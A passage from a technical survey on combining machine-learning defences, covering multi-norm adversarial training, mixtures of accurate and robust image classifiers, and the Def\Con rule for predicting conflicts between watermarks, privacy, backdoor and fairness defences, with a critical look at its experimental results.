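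The models trained on both types classified all their training images correctly, so their difficulty was generalising to new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the models memorised more because they couldn't find features that resist both attacks.

An attacker can also blend perturbation types, using part of each type's limit. For a model trained against both L-infinity noise and small rotations and shifts, blending lowered accuracy to 56.0%, compared with a union accuracy of 65.7%. Blending L-infinity and L1 noise had less effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

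### Training against several types at once

Let $\delta_p$ be the perturbation that an attack of type $p$ finds for an example, and $n$ the number of types. Tramèr and Boneh train on either the worst perturbation or the average over all of them:

$$\max_p\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta_p),y)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac1n\sum_p\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta_p),y)$$

Both methods run a separate attack for each type. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, instead build one perturbation that can switch type at every step. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), works as follows:

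1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation.
2. For each type, take the step that raises the loss fastest for its size under that norm. An L-infinity step changes every value by the same amount, an L2 step follows the gradient, and an L1 step changes only the values with the largest gradients.
3. If a step goes beyond its type's limit, move it back to the nearest allowed point.
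4. Keep whichever result has the highest loss, and start the next step from there.

In symbols, with $v_p$ for the step and $\mathcal P_p$ for the move back inside the limit,

$$\delta_p^{(t+1)}=\mathcal P_p\!\left(\delta^{(t)}+v_p(\delta^{(t)})\right),\qquad \delta^{(t+1)}=\arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}}\ell\!\left(f_\theta(x+\delta_p^{(t+1)}),y\right)$$

The model then trains on the final perturbation, as in ordinary adversarial training. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 with the limits used above: 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1.

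| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| L2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| L1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Worst perturbation | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Average | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

Compared with training against L-infinity alone, MSD triples union accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about two points. If training against each type counts as a separate defence, the combination stays well within Szyller and Asokan's 10-point limits. Averaging has 3.5 points higher clean accuracy than MSD but 6.4 points lower union accuracy. Maini and colleagues attacked only 1,000 test images, so the union figures have a standard error of about 1.5 points. MSD's lead in union accuracy is larger than sampling error would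 explain.

Training on the worst perturbation gave lower union accuracy here than averaging, although it seems the more direct way to raise it. On MNIST, the worst-perturbation method did better than averaging, with a union accuracy of 42.1% against 34.9%, and MSD reached 58.4%. MSD was also easier to tune. About 40% of the MSD settings that Maini and colleagues tried on MNIST gave a union accuracy above 50%, whereas only 10% of the worst-perturbation settings gave more than 40%.

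Hidden gradients caused much of the trouble on MNIST. Nearly all the models kept their accuracy above 50% against gradient attacks, and most of the drop in accuracy came from an attack that needs no gradients. Tramèr and Boneh traced the problem to first-layer filters that ignore pixel values below a threshold. These filters stop small L-infinity changes, but they also remove the gradients that L1 and L2 attacks follow, even though a large change to a few pixels still gets through.

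### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have raised union accuracy, but it remains low on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses several expert networks and a router that controls how they are used for each input. On CIFAR-100, it reached a union accuracy of 18.23% over the three norms, against 15.21% for MSD. On ImageNet-100, its union accuracy was 39.65%, against 35.84% for MSD, and its clean accuracy was 73.58%. *S2O* (2026) adds a regulariser based on the statistics of the model's weights to an existing method for several norms. It reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 at two sets of limits.

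Most robust models are still trained against only one type of perturbation. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard and found that their robust accuracy averaged 23.5 points lower against the worst of several norms than against L-infinity alone. Models trained against L-infinity were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks, including "semantic" ones, which change properties such as colour instead of adding norm-limited noise. A model already robust to L-infinity attacks was briefly fine-tuned on each attack in turn. Training against norm-limited attacks improved resistance to most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks tended to weaken resistance to norm-limited ones. The order in which defences are added could therefore matter even when all of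 them are forms of adversarial training.

Published union figures aren't always comparable. *Generalist++* (2025) defines union robustness as the average of L-infinity and L2 accuracy. By that definition, the model trained only against L-infinity in the table above would score 54.0%, although its accuracy against all three types together is 15.6%.

### Mixing an accurate classifier with a robust one

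Adding robustness to more types of perturbation doesn't recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs. An owner can instead keep two models, an accurate one with no defence and a robust one, and mix their outputs. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, give the mixed score for class $i$ as

$$f_i(x)=\log\big((1-\alpha)\,g_i(x)+\alpha\,h_i(x)\big)$$

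Here $g_i$ and $h_i$ are the probabilities that the accurate and robust models assign to the class, and $\alpha$ is the robust model's weight. The logarithm puts the result in the form that standard attacks use and doesn't change which class ranks highest.

Mixing helps because the robust model tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose the robust model has weight $\alpha=0.6$ and the true class is cat. On a clean image, the accurate model gives cat a probability of 1, and the robust model wrongly gives dog 0.6 and cat 0.4. The mixture gives cat 0.64 and dog 0.36, so the accurate model corrects the mistake. Under attack, the accurate model gives dog a probability of 1, but the robust model gives cat 0.9. The mixture gives cat 0.54 and dog 0.46, so the robust model corrects the accurate model's mistake.

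On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues measured the gap between the robust model's two highest probabilities. The gap averaged 0.774 on attacked images that the model got right and 0.434 on clean images that it got wrong. The accurate model showed the opposite pattern, with an average gap of 0.986 on attacked images, all of which it got wrong, so its confidence under attack does not indicate whether its prediction is correct.

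The mixture also comes with a guarantee. In the worst case, the accurate model gives a wrong class a probability of 1 and the right class 0. The robust model's lead $m$ still decides the answer if $\alpha m\ge 1-\alpha$, or

$$m\ge\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

At $\alpha=0.6$, the required lead is 0.67. Below $\alpha=0.5$, it would exceed 1, the largest possible lead, so the robust model needs at least half the weight. To guarantee robustness on an image, an owner has to prove that the robust model keeps the required lead under every allowed perturbation. Randomised smoothing can provide such a proof, but adversarial training doesn't.

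### Letting a network choose the weight

The best weight depends on the input, since the accurate model is better on clean images and the robust one is usually better on attacked ones. Adaptive smoothing therefore uses a third network to set $\alpha$ for each input. A perfect choice of $\alpha$ would combine the accurate model's accuracy on clean images with the robust model's accuracy on attacked ones, but it would require knowing when the accurate model is wrong. The third network is also a new target, because an attacker can try to make it give more weight to the accurate model, which is undefended.

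Bai and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100 show how much a mixture's robust accuracy depends on the attacks used to train and test it. The robust model alone had 69.17% clean accuracy and 36.98% robust accuracy against AutoAttack. They first trained the mixing network on a simple attack that had no access to the network's gradients. The mixture then had 83.99% clean accuracy and 40.04% robust accuracy against that attack, but only 23.54% against AutoAttack. After training on stronger attacks, it had 80.90% clean accuracy and 32.94% robust accuracy. An attack aimed at the mixing network lowered robust accuracy only to 32.80%.

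The gain of almost 12 points in clean accuracy therefore holds up under strong testing, but robust accuracy falls by about four points. On CIFAR-10, the same approach raised clean accuracy from 84.92% to 91.51% but lowered robust accuracy from 53.09% to 42.66%. This drop of 10.43 points is just over Szyller and Asokan's 10-point limit.

### Widening the confidence gap

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, remove the third network and increase the difference in the robust model's confidence instead. They replace the accurate model's probabilities with a single vote for its top class, so that it can't gain influence by being more confident under attack. They then transform the robust model's raw scores $h(x)$:

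$$u=\text{Clamp}(\text{LN}(h(x))+c),\qquad h'(x)=s\,|u|^p\,\text{sgn}(u)$$

The function LN rescales the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and Clamp pushes low scores towards zero. A power $p$ above 1 then enlarges high scores relative to low ones. These steps shrink small gaps between class scores and widen large ones.

The method tries 512 combinations of $s$, $p$ and $c$. For each, it sets $\alpha$ so that the mixture should keep a chosen share of the robust model's correct answers under attack, 98.5% for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It then selects the combination that lets the accurate model overrule as many of the robust model's mistakes on clean images as possible. The resulting $\alpha$ for CIFAR-10 is 0.999, so the accurate model can overrule the robust model only when the robust model's lead is below about 0.001. The transformation makes such leads common on uncertain images.

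The table compares each mixture with the robust model it contains. Robust accuracy is accuracy against versions of AutoAttack that have access to the whole system, and the last column shows the computation needed per image.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Billions of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust model alone | 93.27 | 71.07 | 121 |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.19 | 69.71 | 151 |
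| CIFAR-100 | Robust model alone | 75.22 | 42.67 | 78 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive smoothing | 85.21 | 38.72 | 117 |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.08 | 41.80 | 108 |
| ImageNet | Robust model alone | 78.92 | 59.56 | 68 |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 81.48 | 58.50 | 137 |

MixedNUTS gains most on CIFAR-100, where it raises clean accuracy by almost eight points and lowers robust accuracy by less than one. Adaptive smoothing raises clean accuracy there by two points more than MixedNUTS does, but lowers robust accuracy by three points more.

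Both the single vote and the transformation can hide gradients, so the attack used a smooth substitute for the mixture to find its direction. Without this correction for the robust model, the attack relied on the transformed scores, and MixedNUTS appeared to have 42.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, slightly more than the robust model alone. The gradient-free part of the attack revealed the problem by finding 12 vulnerable images that the other parts had missed. It found none with the correction. A second way of avoiding the hidden gradients gave results within 0.4 points of the first on all three datasets. These checks are good evidence that the small losses in the table are real, though they don't rule out a better attack.

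### What extra training data adds

Some of the improvement in robust models comes from more data. Bai and colleagues' comparison for adaptive smoothing includes several CIFAR-10 models trained with TRADES, the fixed-penalty method described earlier.

| Training data | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 85.29 | 57.20 |
| With extra unlabelled images | 91.10 | 65.88 |
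| With images from an earlier diffusion model | 92.23 | 66.58 |
| With images from a newer diffusion model | 93.25 | 70.69 |

A diffusion model generates images by gradually removing noise. Clean and robust accuracy both rise across these results, but the results come from different papers, so data may not explain the whole difference. Adding adaptive smoothing to the last model gives 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy, a much smaller change than the one from the extra data.

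Mixing helps more on CIFAR-100. A model trained with extra unlabelled images had 69.15% clean and 36.88% robust accuracy, and one trained with generated images had 75.22% and 42.67%. MixedNUTS raised the second model's clean accuracy by another eight points. Part of that gain also comes from data, because the accurate model in the mixture was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger set of photographs.

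### The cost of several attacks or several models

Training on the worst or average perturbation takes about three times as many attack steps for three perturbation types as for one. MSD can need less computation because all the candidate steps use the same gradient, and each extra type mainly adds another evaluation of the loss.

MixedNUTS needs no new training if both of the models it mixes already exist, but it must run both for every prediction. Attacking 1,000 images to set its constants took about an hour for CIFAR-100 and almost three hours for ImageNet on one graphics card. Searching for the constants took under ten seconds on a laptop. Running both models adds 25% to the computation on CIFAR-10, where the accurate model is small, and doubles it on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 system also stores 500 million parameters instead of 267 million.

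An owner could instead use the same computation for one larger robust model. Bai and colleagues trained a TRADES model the same size as a mixture, but its clean and robust accuracy were no better than the smaller version's. They kept the original training settings, which probably didn't suit the larger network, so a well-tuned large model might do better.

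## Choosing unmodified defences by where and how they act

Most of the methods so far change how a model trains. An owner can instead take published defences as they are and use a rule to choose ones that shouldn't interfere with each other.

### Separation by pipeline stage

The simplest rule accepts two defences only if they act at different stages of the pipeline. Duddu and colleagues call this rule mutually exclusive placement and use it as a baseline.

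Defences at different stages change different things, which makes the rule plausible, but they can still conflict because each stage builds on the one before. A watermark in the data works only if the model learns it, so a change to the training can defeat the watermark without altering the data. Choosing defences by stage would therefore wrongly allow a backdoor watermark followed by DP-SGD, even though Szyller and Asokan found that watermark accuracy collapsed when the two were combined.

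The rule can also reject a combination that works, such as a data watermark with a backdoor model watermark. In models with both, Duddu and colleagues detected the data watermark every time, and the accuracy of the model watermark was 99.96% on Fashion-MNIST and 100% on UTKFace. Each watermark marks only a tenth of the images, so one need not interfere with the other. However, Duddu and colleagues made both with the same backdoor method, and two unrelated kinds of watermark would be a harder test.

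### The four steps of Def\Con

Def\Con starts from the pipeline stage and adds the two causes of conflict described earlier: a later defence can remove a weakness that an earlier one depends on, or overwrite the earlier one's changes. An engineer takes two defences in the order they will be applied and works through these steps:

1. Check whether both defences act at the same stage. If they do, go to step 2. Otherwise, go to step 3.
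2. Look at what the later defence changes. If it changes the whole model or every training record, the pair conflicts. If it changes only some records or predictions, or nothing at all, there is no conflict.
3. Check whether the earlier defence relies on a risk, as a backdoor watermark relies on poisoning. If it doesn't, there is no conflict.
4. Check whether the later defence reduces that risk, either by design or as a side effect. If it does, the pair conflicts. Otherwise, there is no conflict.

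Duddu and colleagues classify the changes in step 2 as global, local or none. Pruning is global because it alters the model, and replacing a whole dataset with synthetic records is also global. Watermarking some of the images is local. Fingerprints and explanations change nothing, so they belong to the third category. A later global change counts as a conflict because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on a new objective loses what it learned from an earlier one.

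The steps reduce to one formula. Let $S_i$ be the stage of defence $i$, $C_i$ its type of change, $R_i$ the risk it relies on (if any) and $P_i$ the set of risks it reduces. With defence 1 applied first, the pair conflicts if

$$(S_1=S_2\ \text{ and }\ C_2=\text{global})\quad\text{or}\quad(S_1\neq S_2\ \text{ and }\ R_1\in P_2)$$

### The attributes of eleven defences

To use the steps, an engineer needs four facts about each defence. The table gives them for the eleven that Duddu and colleagues tested.

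| Defence | Stage | Type of change | Relies on a risk? | Reduces a risk that another defence relies on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model watermark, backdoor | Before | Local | Yes | No |
| Data watermark | Before | Local | Yes | No |
| Adversarial training | During | Global | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning against backdoors | During | Global | No | Yes |
| Model watermark, changed loss | During | Global | Yes | No |
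| DP-SGD | During | Global | No | Yes |
| Fairness penalty | During | Global | No | No |
| Pruning against backdoors | After | Global | No | Yes |
| Model watermark, DAWN | After | Local | No | No |
| Fingerprint | After | None | No | No |
| Explanations | After | None | No | No |

For these defences, the risk in the last two columns is backdoor poisoning. Fine-tuning and pruning reduce it by design, while adversarial training and DP-SGD count as reducing it through side effects. A watermark such as radioactive data, which relies on a different weakness, needs a separate answer in step 4.

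The entry for DAWN is debatable, because a thief's copy has to memorise DAWN's deliberate errors much as a model memorises a backdoor. The entry does not affect the results, since DAWN acts at the last stage and step 3 concerns only defences with a stage after them. But Def\Con considers only the owner's defences, so it misses the possibility that a thief could erase the errors by training the copy with DP-SGD.

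The eleven defences form 48 pairs, excluding seven in which both defences serve the same purpose, such as two model watermarks. Based on the table, Def\Con accepts 29 pairs if pruning comes before any other defence at its stage. Separation by stage accepts 32. The two methods disagree on 15 pairs. Six are same-stage pairs that only Def\Con accepts. The other nine, which only separation by stage accepts, each combine a watermark with a later defence that reduces backdoors.

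### Two worked cases

Suppose one owner watermarks a dataset to detect unauthorised use, then fine-tunes the model to remove any backdoors, while a second owner combines the same watermark with a fairness penalty and explanations. The second owner's three defences form three pairs to check. In every pair, the two defences act at different stages, so step 2 doesn't apply.

| Earlier defence | Later defence | Step 3: earlier one relies on a risk? | Step 4: later one reduces it? | Result |
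|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data watermark | Fine-tuning | Yes, backdoors | Yes | Conflict |
| Data watermark | Fairness penalty | Yes, backdoors | No | No conflict |
| Data watermark | Explanations | Yes, backdoors | No | No conflict |
| Fairness penalty | Explanations | No | – | No conflict |

The watermark conflicts with fine-tuning because it teaches the model to link a small white square with a planted label. Fine-tuning retrains the last layers on a tenth of the training data, chosen to contain no poisoned images, and this weakens the link whether an owner or an attacker planted it.

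On Fashion-MNIST, fine-tuning cut the watermark detection rate from 100% to zero. On UTKFace, the rate averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 40 points, consistent with detection succeeding in four of five runs and failing in one. The backdoor protection remained effective on Fashion-MNIST, where attack success was 10.18%, close to the 9.94% with fine-tuning alone.

The owner can look for a replacement in the table. Pruning is incompatible with the data watermark for the same reason as fine-tuning, so neither backdoor defence can be used with it. An owner who mainly wants to prove that a model was stolen has more choice, because Def\Con accepts fine-tuning with DAWN on the grounds that fine-tuning relies on no risk.

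When Duddu and colleagues combined a watermark with a fairness penalty and explanations, they measured a clean accuracy of 77.53% on UTKFace, slightly above the 76.85% with the fairness penalty alone. The watermark was still fully detectable. The equalised odds gap was zero in every run, compared with 10.89 points for the fairness penalty alone. A watermark has no obvious way to make a model fairer, so the zero gap needs checking before anyone relies on it.

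### Three or more defences

Duddu and colleagues extend Def\Con to larger combinations by breaking them into pairs:

1. Group the defences by stage.
2. If a stage has several defences, list every possible order and check each neighbouring pair. When a pair conflicts, discard every order in which those two appear side by side in that sequence.
3. If an order survives, treat the defences at that stage as one unit.
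4. Compare the units from different stages. They conflict if any defence in the earlier unit relies on a risk that any defence in the later unit reduces.
5. Reject the combination if a stage has no surviving order or if two units conflict.

Three defences A, B and C at the same stage can be applied in six orders. If B conflicts with A when applied directly after it, the engineer can discard ABC and CAB without checking their other pairs.

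The flowchart makes most of this search unnecessary. Step 2 of the pairwise method depends only on the later defence's type of change, and an order fails if that change is global. A stage can therefore hold at most one defence with a global change, and it has to go first. For example, pruning can come before DAWN and explanations, but not after them. For five defences at one stage, this rule replaces a list of 120 orders.

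Under the shortcut, Def\Con lets an owner use only one of the five tested defences that act during training, because all five make global changes. This rules out combining DP-SGD with adversarial training or with a fairness penalty, two of the pairs that penalties, constraints and games are meant to make possible. An engineer could train with one defence and then fine-tune with the other, or alternate between them. Duddu and colleagues regard both approaches as non-standard uses of existing defences and leave most such tests to future work.

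### Conflicts that appear only among three

Checking defences in pairs can miss a conflict that appears only when all three are combined. Suppose a model's owner uses adversarial training and accepts a loss of up to 10 points in robust accuracy. Two other defences each reduce it by six points, so adding either one is acceptable. If the losses add up, adding both reduces robust accuracy by 12 points, which exceeds the limit.

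One possible example is the combination of adversarial training, explanations and DAWN that Duddu and colleagues tested on Fashion-MNIST. They measured the error in the explanations.

| Defences | Explanation error |
|---|---|
| Explanations alone | 0.12 |
| With adversarial training | 0.22 |
| With DAWN | 0.11 |
| With both | 0.96 |

They present the combination of all three as a success. Under their own rule, a combination conflicts if even one metric is worse on either dataset, so this one should fail. The result is also odd, because DAWN changes very few of the model's answers and did not harm the explanations without adversarial training. On UTKFace, the error with all three was 0.17, lower than the 0.59 for explanations alone. The 0.96 could therefore be a measurement or reporting error, and someone would need to repeat the experiment to find out.

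### Two versions of the same-stage rule

The formal appendix to the paper gives a narrower condition for conflict at the same stage. In the flowchart, any later global change causes a conflict. In the appendix, both changes have to be global:

$$S_1=S_2\ \text{ and }\ C_1=C_2=\text{global}$$

The flowchart and the appendix differ when a local change, or no change, comes before a global one. For example, an owner might watermark some records and then replace the entire dataset with synthetic data. This is a conflict according to the flowchart but not the appendix. The flowchart's answer is more plausible because the synthetic records might not carry the watermark. It also fits the paper's explanation that a global change overrides whatever came before it. Adding the watermark after generating the synthetic data avoids the problem under either version.

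The pairs that Duddu and colleagues tested don't show which version is right, because whenever both defences acted at the same stage, the later one made a local change or none. If the owner can choose the order, the two versions allow the same combinations, since both rule out two global changes at one stage and both allow a single global change that comes first.

That agreement depends on checking every pair. The algorithm for larger combinations checks only neighbouring defences within a stage, whereas the appendix defines a conflict over all pairs. For example, a combination might apply pruning, then DAWN, then an adjustment of the decision thresholds for each group, which Duddu and colleagues class as a global change. Because DAWN's change is local, it conflicts with neither of its neighbours under the appendix's condition. Pruning and the threshold adjustment do conflict, but checking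 only neighbours would miss this. Under the flowchart's rule, checking neighbours is enough.

### What the proofs establish

Duddu and colleagues prove that Def\Con is consistent, meaning that it never classifies a pair of defences as both conflicting and aligned, and partially complete, meaning that it classifies every pair. The appendix lists two conditions for a conflict and defines alignment as the absence of both, so every pair is either conflicting or aligned, and never both. Consistency also holds for larger combinations, which conflict if any pair in them does.

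Neither proof shows that the answer is right, since a rule that classed every pair as compatible would also give each pair exactly one answer. To show that accepted combinations work, the authors would need to prove that their conditions capture every cause of conflict. They acknowledge that real interactions can be more complex, and they rely on experiments instead of a proof.

The guarantee of a single answer also depends on everyone filling in the table the same way. For FairPATE, which builds fairness and privacy into the labelling of training data, the result depends on one entry. Duddu and colleagues classify its changes as local, which gives no conflict. Elsewhere in the paper, they classify private or fair data generation before training as global. If they classified FairPATE's changes as global too, the same pair would be a conflict.

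### Conflicts in the other direction

Steps 3 and 4 only check for harm to the earlier defence. They miss cases where the earlier defence removes a weakness that the later one relies on. For example, fingerprints made from adversarial examples fail if the owner's model has had adversarial training, as described earlier. Adversarial training comes first and relies on no risk, so Def\Con stops at step 3 and accepts the pair. Duddu and colleagues include this failure in their survey, but they tested Def\Con with dataset inference, a different kind of fingerprint.

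An extra check could catch such cases by also reporting a conflict when $R_2\in P_1$, meaning that the earlier defence reduces a risk the later one relies on. The check would not change any of the answers for the eleven defences in the table.

The same gap affects Def\Con's explanation for a pair it classifies correctly. It rejects a backdoor watermark followed by adversarial training because it predicts that the watermark will be harmed, but in Szyller and Asokan's experiments the harm was to adversarial training, the later defence. An owner who trusted Def\Con's explanation might try to fix the pair by strengthening the watermark, which could reduce robustness further.

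### Differential privacy in a combination

Duddu and colleagues argue that adding other defences to differential privacy uses no extra privacy budget. They say that the privacy guarantee covers changes made to the data before private training, and that anything applied afterwards uses none of the budget.

A change before training preserves the privacy guarantee only if it treats each record separately, as pasting a square onto an image does. Deleting records to balance two groups doesn't treat them separately, so it weakened the guarantee in the pipeline that Yaghini and colleagues studied. A step after training leaves the privacy budget unchanged only if it doesn't use the private records again. Adjusting decision thresholds on those records would use more of the budget.

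### Applying the steps to other defences

Aalto University describes the method as generally applicable because its steps aren't specific to any defence. To add a new defence, an engineer has to find the stage at which it acts, the type of change it makes, any risk it relies on and the risks it reduces. Side effects are the hardest to establish, since the paper that introduces a defence may not include tests against unrelated attacks. Waheed and colleagues organise the AMULET library by risk, with separate modules for attacks, defences and metrics, so an engineer can use it to run a defence against an attack it wasn't designed to stop.

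Duddu and colleagues also considered rejecting any pair in which one defence increases the risk that the other protects against. They found this rule too restrictive because it would discard pairs that work, such as adversarial training with dataset inference. Nobody can apply it to the many interactions that haven't been studied, either.

With Def\Con, the hospital in the first section can use only one of the tested defences against altered X-rays, privacy leaks and unequal errors, because they all make global changes during training. If it chooses DP-SGD, it can add DAWN to help detect copying, but the table lists no compatible defence against altered X-rays or unequal errors.

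The hospital could avoid the clash by using versions of these defences that act at other stages. The steps would allow private synthetic data before training, adversarial training during it and adjusted decision thresholds afterwards. But Duddu and colleagues left the synthetic data and threshold methods out of their tests because both were designed for tables of records and didn't work on their images. The hospital would therefore first have to find versions that work on X-rays.

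## How well the predictions match trained models

Duddu and colleagues tested Def\Con on 38 pairs of defences. They took the correct answers for eight pairs from earlier studies. For the other 30, they trained models and compared each defence's protection when combined with its protection alone. They scored the predictions by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two percentages in each row of the table. In the first row, for example, 80% and 100% average to 90%.

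| Test | Method | Working pairs accepted | Conflicting pairs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight earlier pairs | Def\Con | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 90% |
| Eight earlier pairs | Separation by stage | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 40% |
| 30 new pairs | Def\Con | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 81% |
| 30 new pairs | Separation by stage | 16 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 36% |
| 30 new pairs, one retuned | Def\Con | 23 of 23 | 5 of 7 | 86% |

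A method that accepted every pair would score 50% on each test, which is better than separation by stage. It would also get 22 of the 30 new pairs right, only five fewer than Def\Con's 27. The paper reports 18 right answers out of 30 for separation by stage, but its counts add up to 16.

### The eight earlier pairs

The first test is weak evidence because Duddu and colleagues had refined Def\Con's steps using the same research that supplied the test's eight pairs. Six of the pairs come from Szyller and Asokan. The other two are FairPATE's combination of fairness and privacy, and DP-SGD with explanations.

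Def\Con made one error, which was to reject the combination of radioactive data and DP-SGD even though it works. The error comes from the table of attributes, not from the steps. The table treats every data watermark as a backdoor, but radioactive data relies on a different weakness. An engineer who entered that weakness instead would accept the pair unless there was evidence that DP-SGD removes the weakness.

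A prediction counts as correct if its answer is right, even if the reason is wrong. For example, Def\Con rejects a backdoor watermark followed by adversarial training because it predicts that the model will lose the watermark. This counts as correct even though the trained model kept the watermark and lost robustness instead.

### The 30 new pairs

The next table groups the new pairs by the way Def\Con reaches its answer.

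| Situation | Prediction | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same stage, later defence changes little or nothing | Works | 6 | 6 |
| Same stage, later defence makes a global change | Conflict | 0 | – |
| Different stages, earlier defence relies on no risk | Works | 11 | 9 |
| Different stages, later defence leaves the needed risk alone | Works | 8 | 7 |
| Different stages, later defence reduces the needed risk | Conflict | 5 | 5 |

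In all five conflicts that Def\Con caught, a watermark was followed by fine-tuning or pruning to remove backdoors. It missed all three conflicts of other kinds.

The results for two of the five pairs were also nearly certain in advance. In those pairs, the owner's watermark and the attacker's backdoor were the same white square, so the defence could not remove the backdoor without removing the watermark. Watermark accuracy and attack success therefore measured the same thing, and both were 10.18% after fine-tuning on Fashion-MNIST.

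The score is also imprecise because it is based on only eight conflicts. If those eight were a random sample, the true share of conflicts that Def\Con catches could plausibly be from 24% to 91%.

Some of the labels are debatable because Duddu and colleagues set no numerical threshold for how much worse a result must be to count as a conflict. They count pruning with DAWN as a successful combination, although backdoor success on face images averaged 40.20%, compared with 8.59% for pruning alone. The results varied widely between runs, so this difference could be chance. They also count adversarial training followed by explanations as successful, although the explanation error on Fashion-MNIST rose from 0.12 to 0.22. On face images it fell from 0.59 to 0.15. If both pairs counted as conflicts, Def\Con's score before tuning would fall from 81% to 75%.

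The test leaves out the ten pairs in which both defences act during training. Def\Con and separation by stage predict that all ten conflict, but nobody has checked those predictions, so the rule about global changes at the same stage has no experimental support here. Def\Con's score before tuning would rise to 92% if all ten pairs conflict, and fall to 66% if all ten can be made to work without modifying the defences.

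The pair DP-SGD followed by pruning is also missing. Duddu and colleagues started from 48 pairs and subtracted the eight earlier ones and the ten that act during training. But one pair they subtracted, FairPATE's, uses defences from outside the original eleven, so it was never among the 48. They should have had 31 pairs left instead of 30.

The experiments also included census records, where only four of the eleven defences could be used. These gave two valid pairs, explanations with an evasion defence and explanations with a fairness defence. Both pairs worked, as predicted, so they can't show whether Def\Con detects conflicts in tables of records.

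### The three errors

The most serious error was predicting that adversarial training followed by pruning would work. The combination cut robust accuracy from 76.59% to 46.00% on Fashion-MNIST and from 37.38% to zero on faces. Duddu and colleagues tried four strengths of adversarial training and a range of pruning thresholds, but no setting solved the problem. They suspect that the parameters that memorise poisoned examples overlap with those that store what the model learned from adversarial examples.

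Def\Con misses this conflict because it checks for overwriting only when both defences act at the same stage. Pruning acts later, on the finished model, and can still destroy what training achieved. Extending the check to all stages would catch this conflict, but it would also reject four of the new pairs that worked, including a watermark followed by a fairness penalty. The score before tuning would drop from 81% to 78%. A useful rule would have to predict which global changes destroy earlier work, and the label "global" isn't enough to predict that.

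The second error is the prediction for combining a fairness penalty with dataset inference, the fingerprint. On the fair model, the p-value averaged 0.68, which is no evidence of ownership, and none of 36 settings helped. Duddu and colleagues suggest that fairness moves the decision boundary the fingerprint depends on. However, the owner takes the fingerprint after training, when the boundary has already moved. This suggests that the fingerprint fails because the fair model treats its training data and other data too similarly to tell them apart.

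The third error concerns combining a data watermark with DAWN, which weakened DAWN's watermark on faces. Tuning resolved this conflict and raised Def\Con's score to 86%. One of the 18 settings tried raised DAWN's watermark accuracy from 62.26% to 70.19%. It used a smaller trigger, marked 30% of the images instead of 10%, and altered 2% of the model's answers instead of 0.2%. Clean accuracy fell from 78.94% to 75.98%, about four points below the accuracy with the data watermark alone. Because this setting was the best of 18, its result probably looks good partly by chance.

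Duddu and colleagues also tried adjusting settings to remove the five conflicts that Def\Con had predicted correctly. They succeeded only for a data watermark with pruning, and only on Fashion-MNIST. They point out that a failed search doesn't prove two defences incompatible, since a wider search might find settings that work.

### Trials with three defences

Duddu and colleagues describe five trials with three defences, but their table lists six. They built each combination from pairs that had already worked, and Def\Con accepted all six. The trials therefore show that some sets of three can work, but they don't test whether Def\Con would reject a set that doesn't. They are also fairly easy cases, because every combination ends with explanations or DAWN, and neither changes the model.

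Two of the trials have identical figures for Fashion-MNIST. One uses fine-tuning against backdoors and the other uses pruning. Both also use explanations and DAWN. The table compares them with the results for smaller combinations that include pruning.

| Defences on Fashion-MNIST | Clean accuracy (%) | Backdoor success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 86.48 | 66.44 |
| Pruning, explanations | 84.62 | 76.11 |
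| Pruning, DAWN | 85.09 | 59.48 |
| Pruning, explanations, DAWN | 89.47 | 9.81 |
| Fine-tuning, explanations, DAWN | 89.47 | 9.81 |

The last two rows also match in explanation error, watermark accuracy and every standard deviation. Pruning never came close to 9.81% in the smaller combinations, and fine-tuning alone gave 9.94%, so somebody probably copied the fine-tuning results into the row for pruning. The trial with pruning therefore has a usable result only on faces, where backdoor success was 1.85%.

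Three other trials used only face images because they included fairness. The hardest applied a fairness penalty, then pruning, then explanations, so two defences made global changes. It kept the equalised odds gap at 8.12 points and backdoor success at 0.13%, with a clean accuracy of 69.42%. The remaining trial, which used adversarial training, had the unexplained jump in explanation error described earlier. Only the fine-tuning trial therefore had a credible success on both datasets. In that trial, an attacker's backdoor still worked on faces 66.74% of the time, ten points more than with fine-tuning alone, although the results varied widely between runs.

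### Testing hundreds of combinations automatically

The Landseer system tests combinations of defences instead of predicting how well they will work. Sharma and colleagues had examined 35 defences and got 11 of them working in the system. They then tested more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small image classifier.

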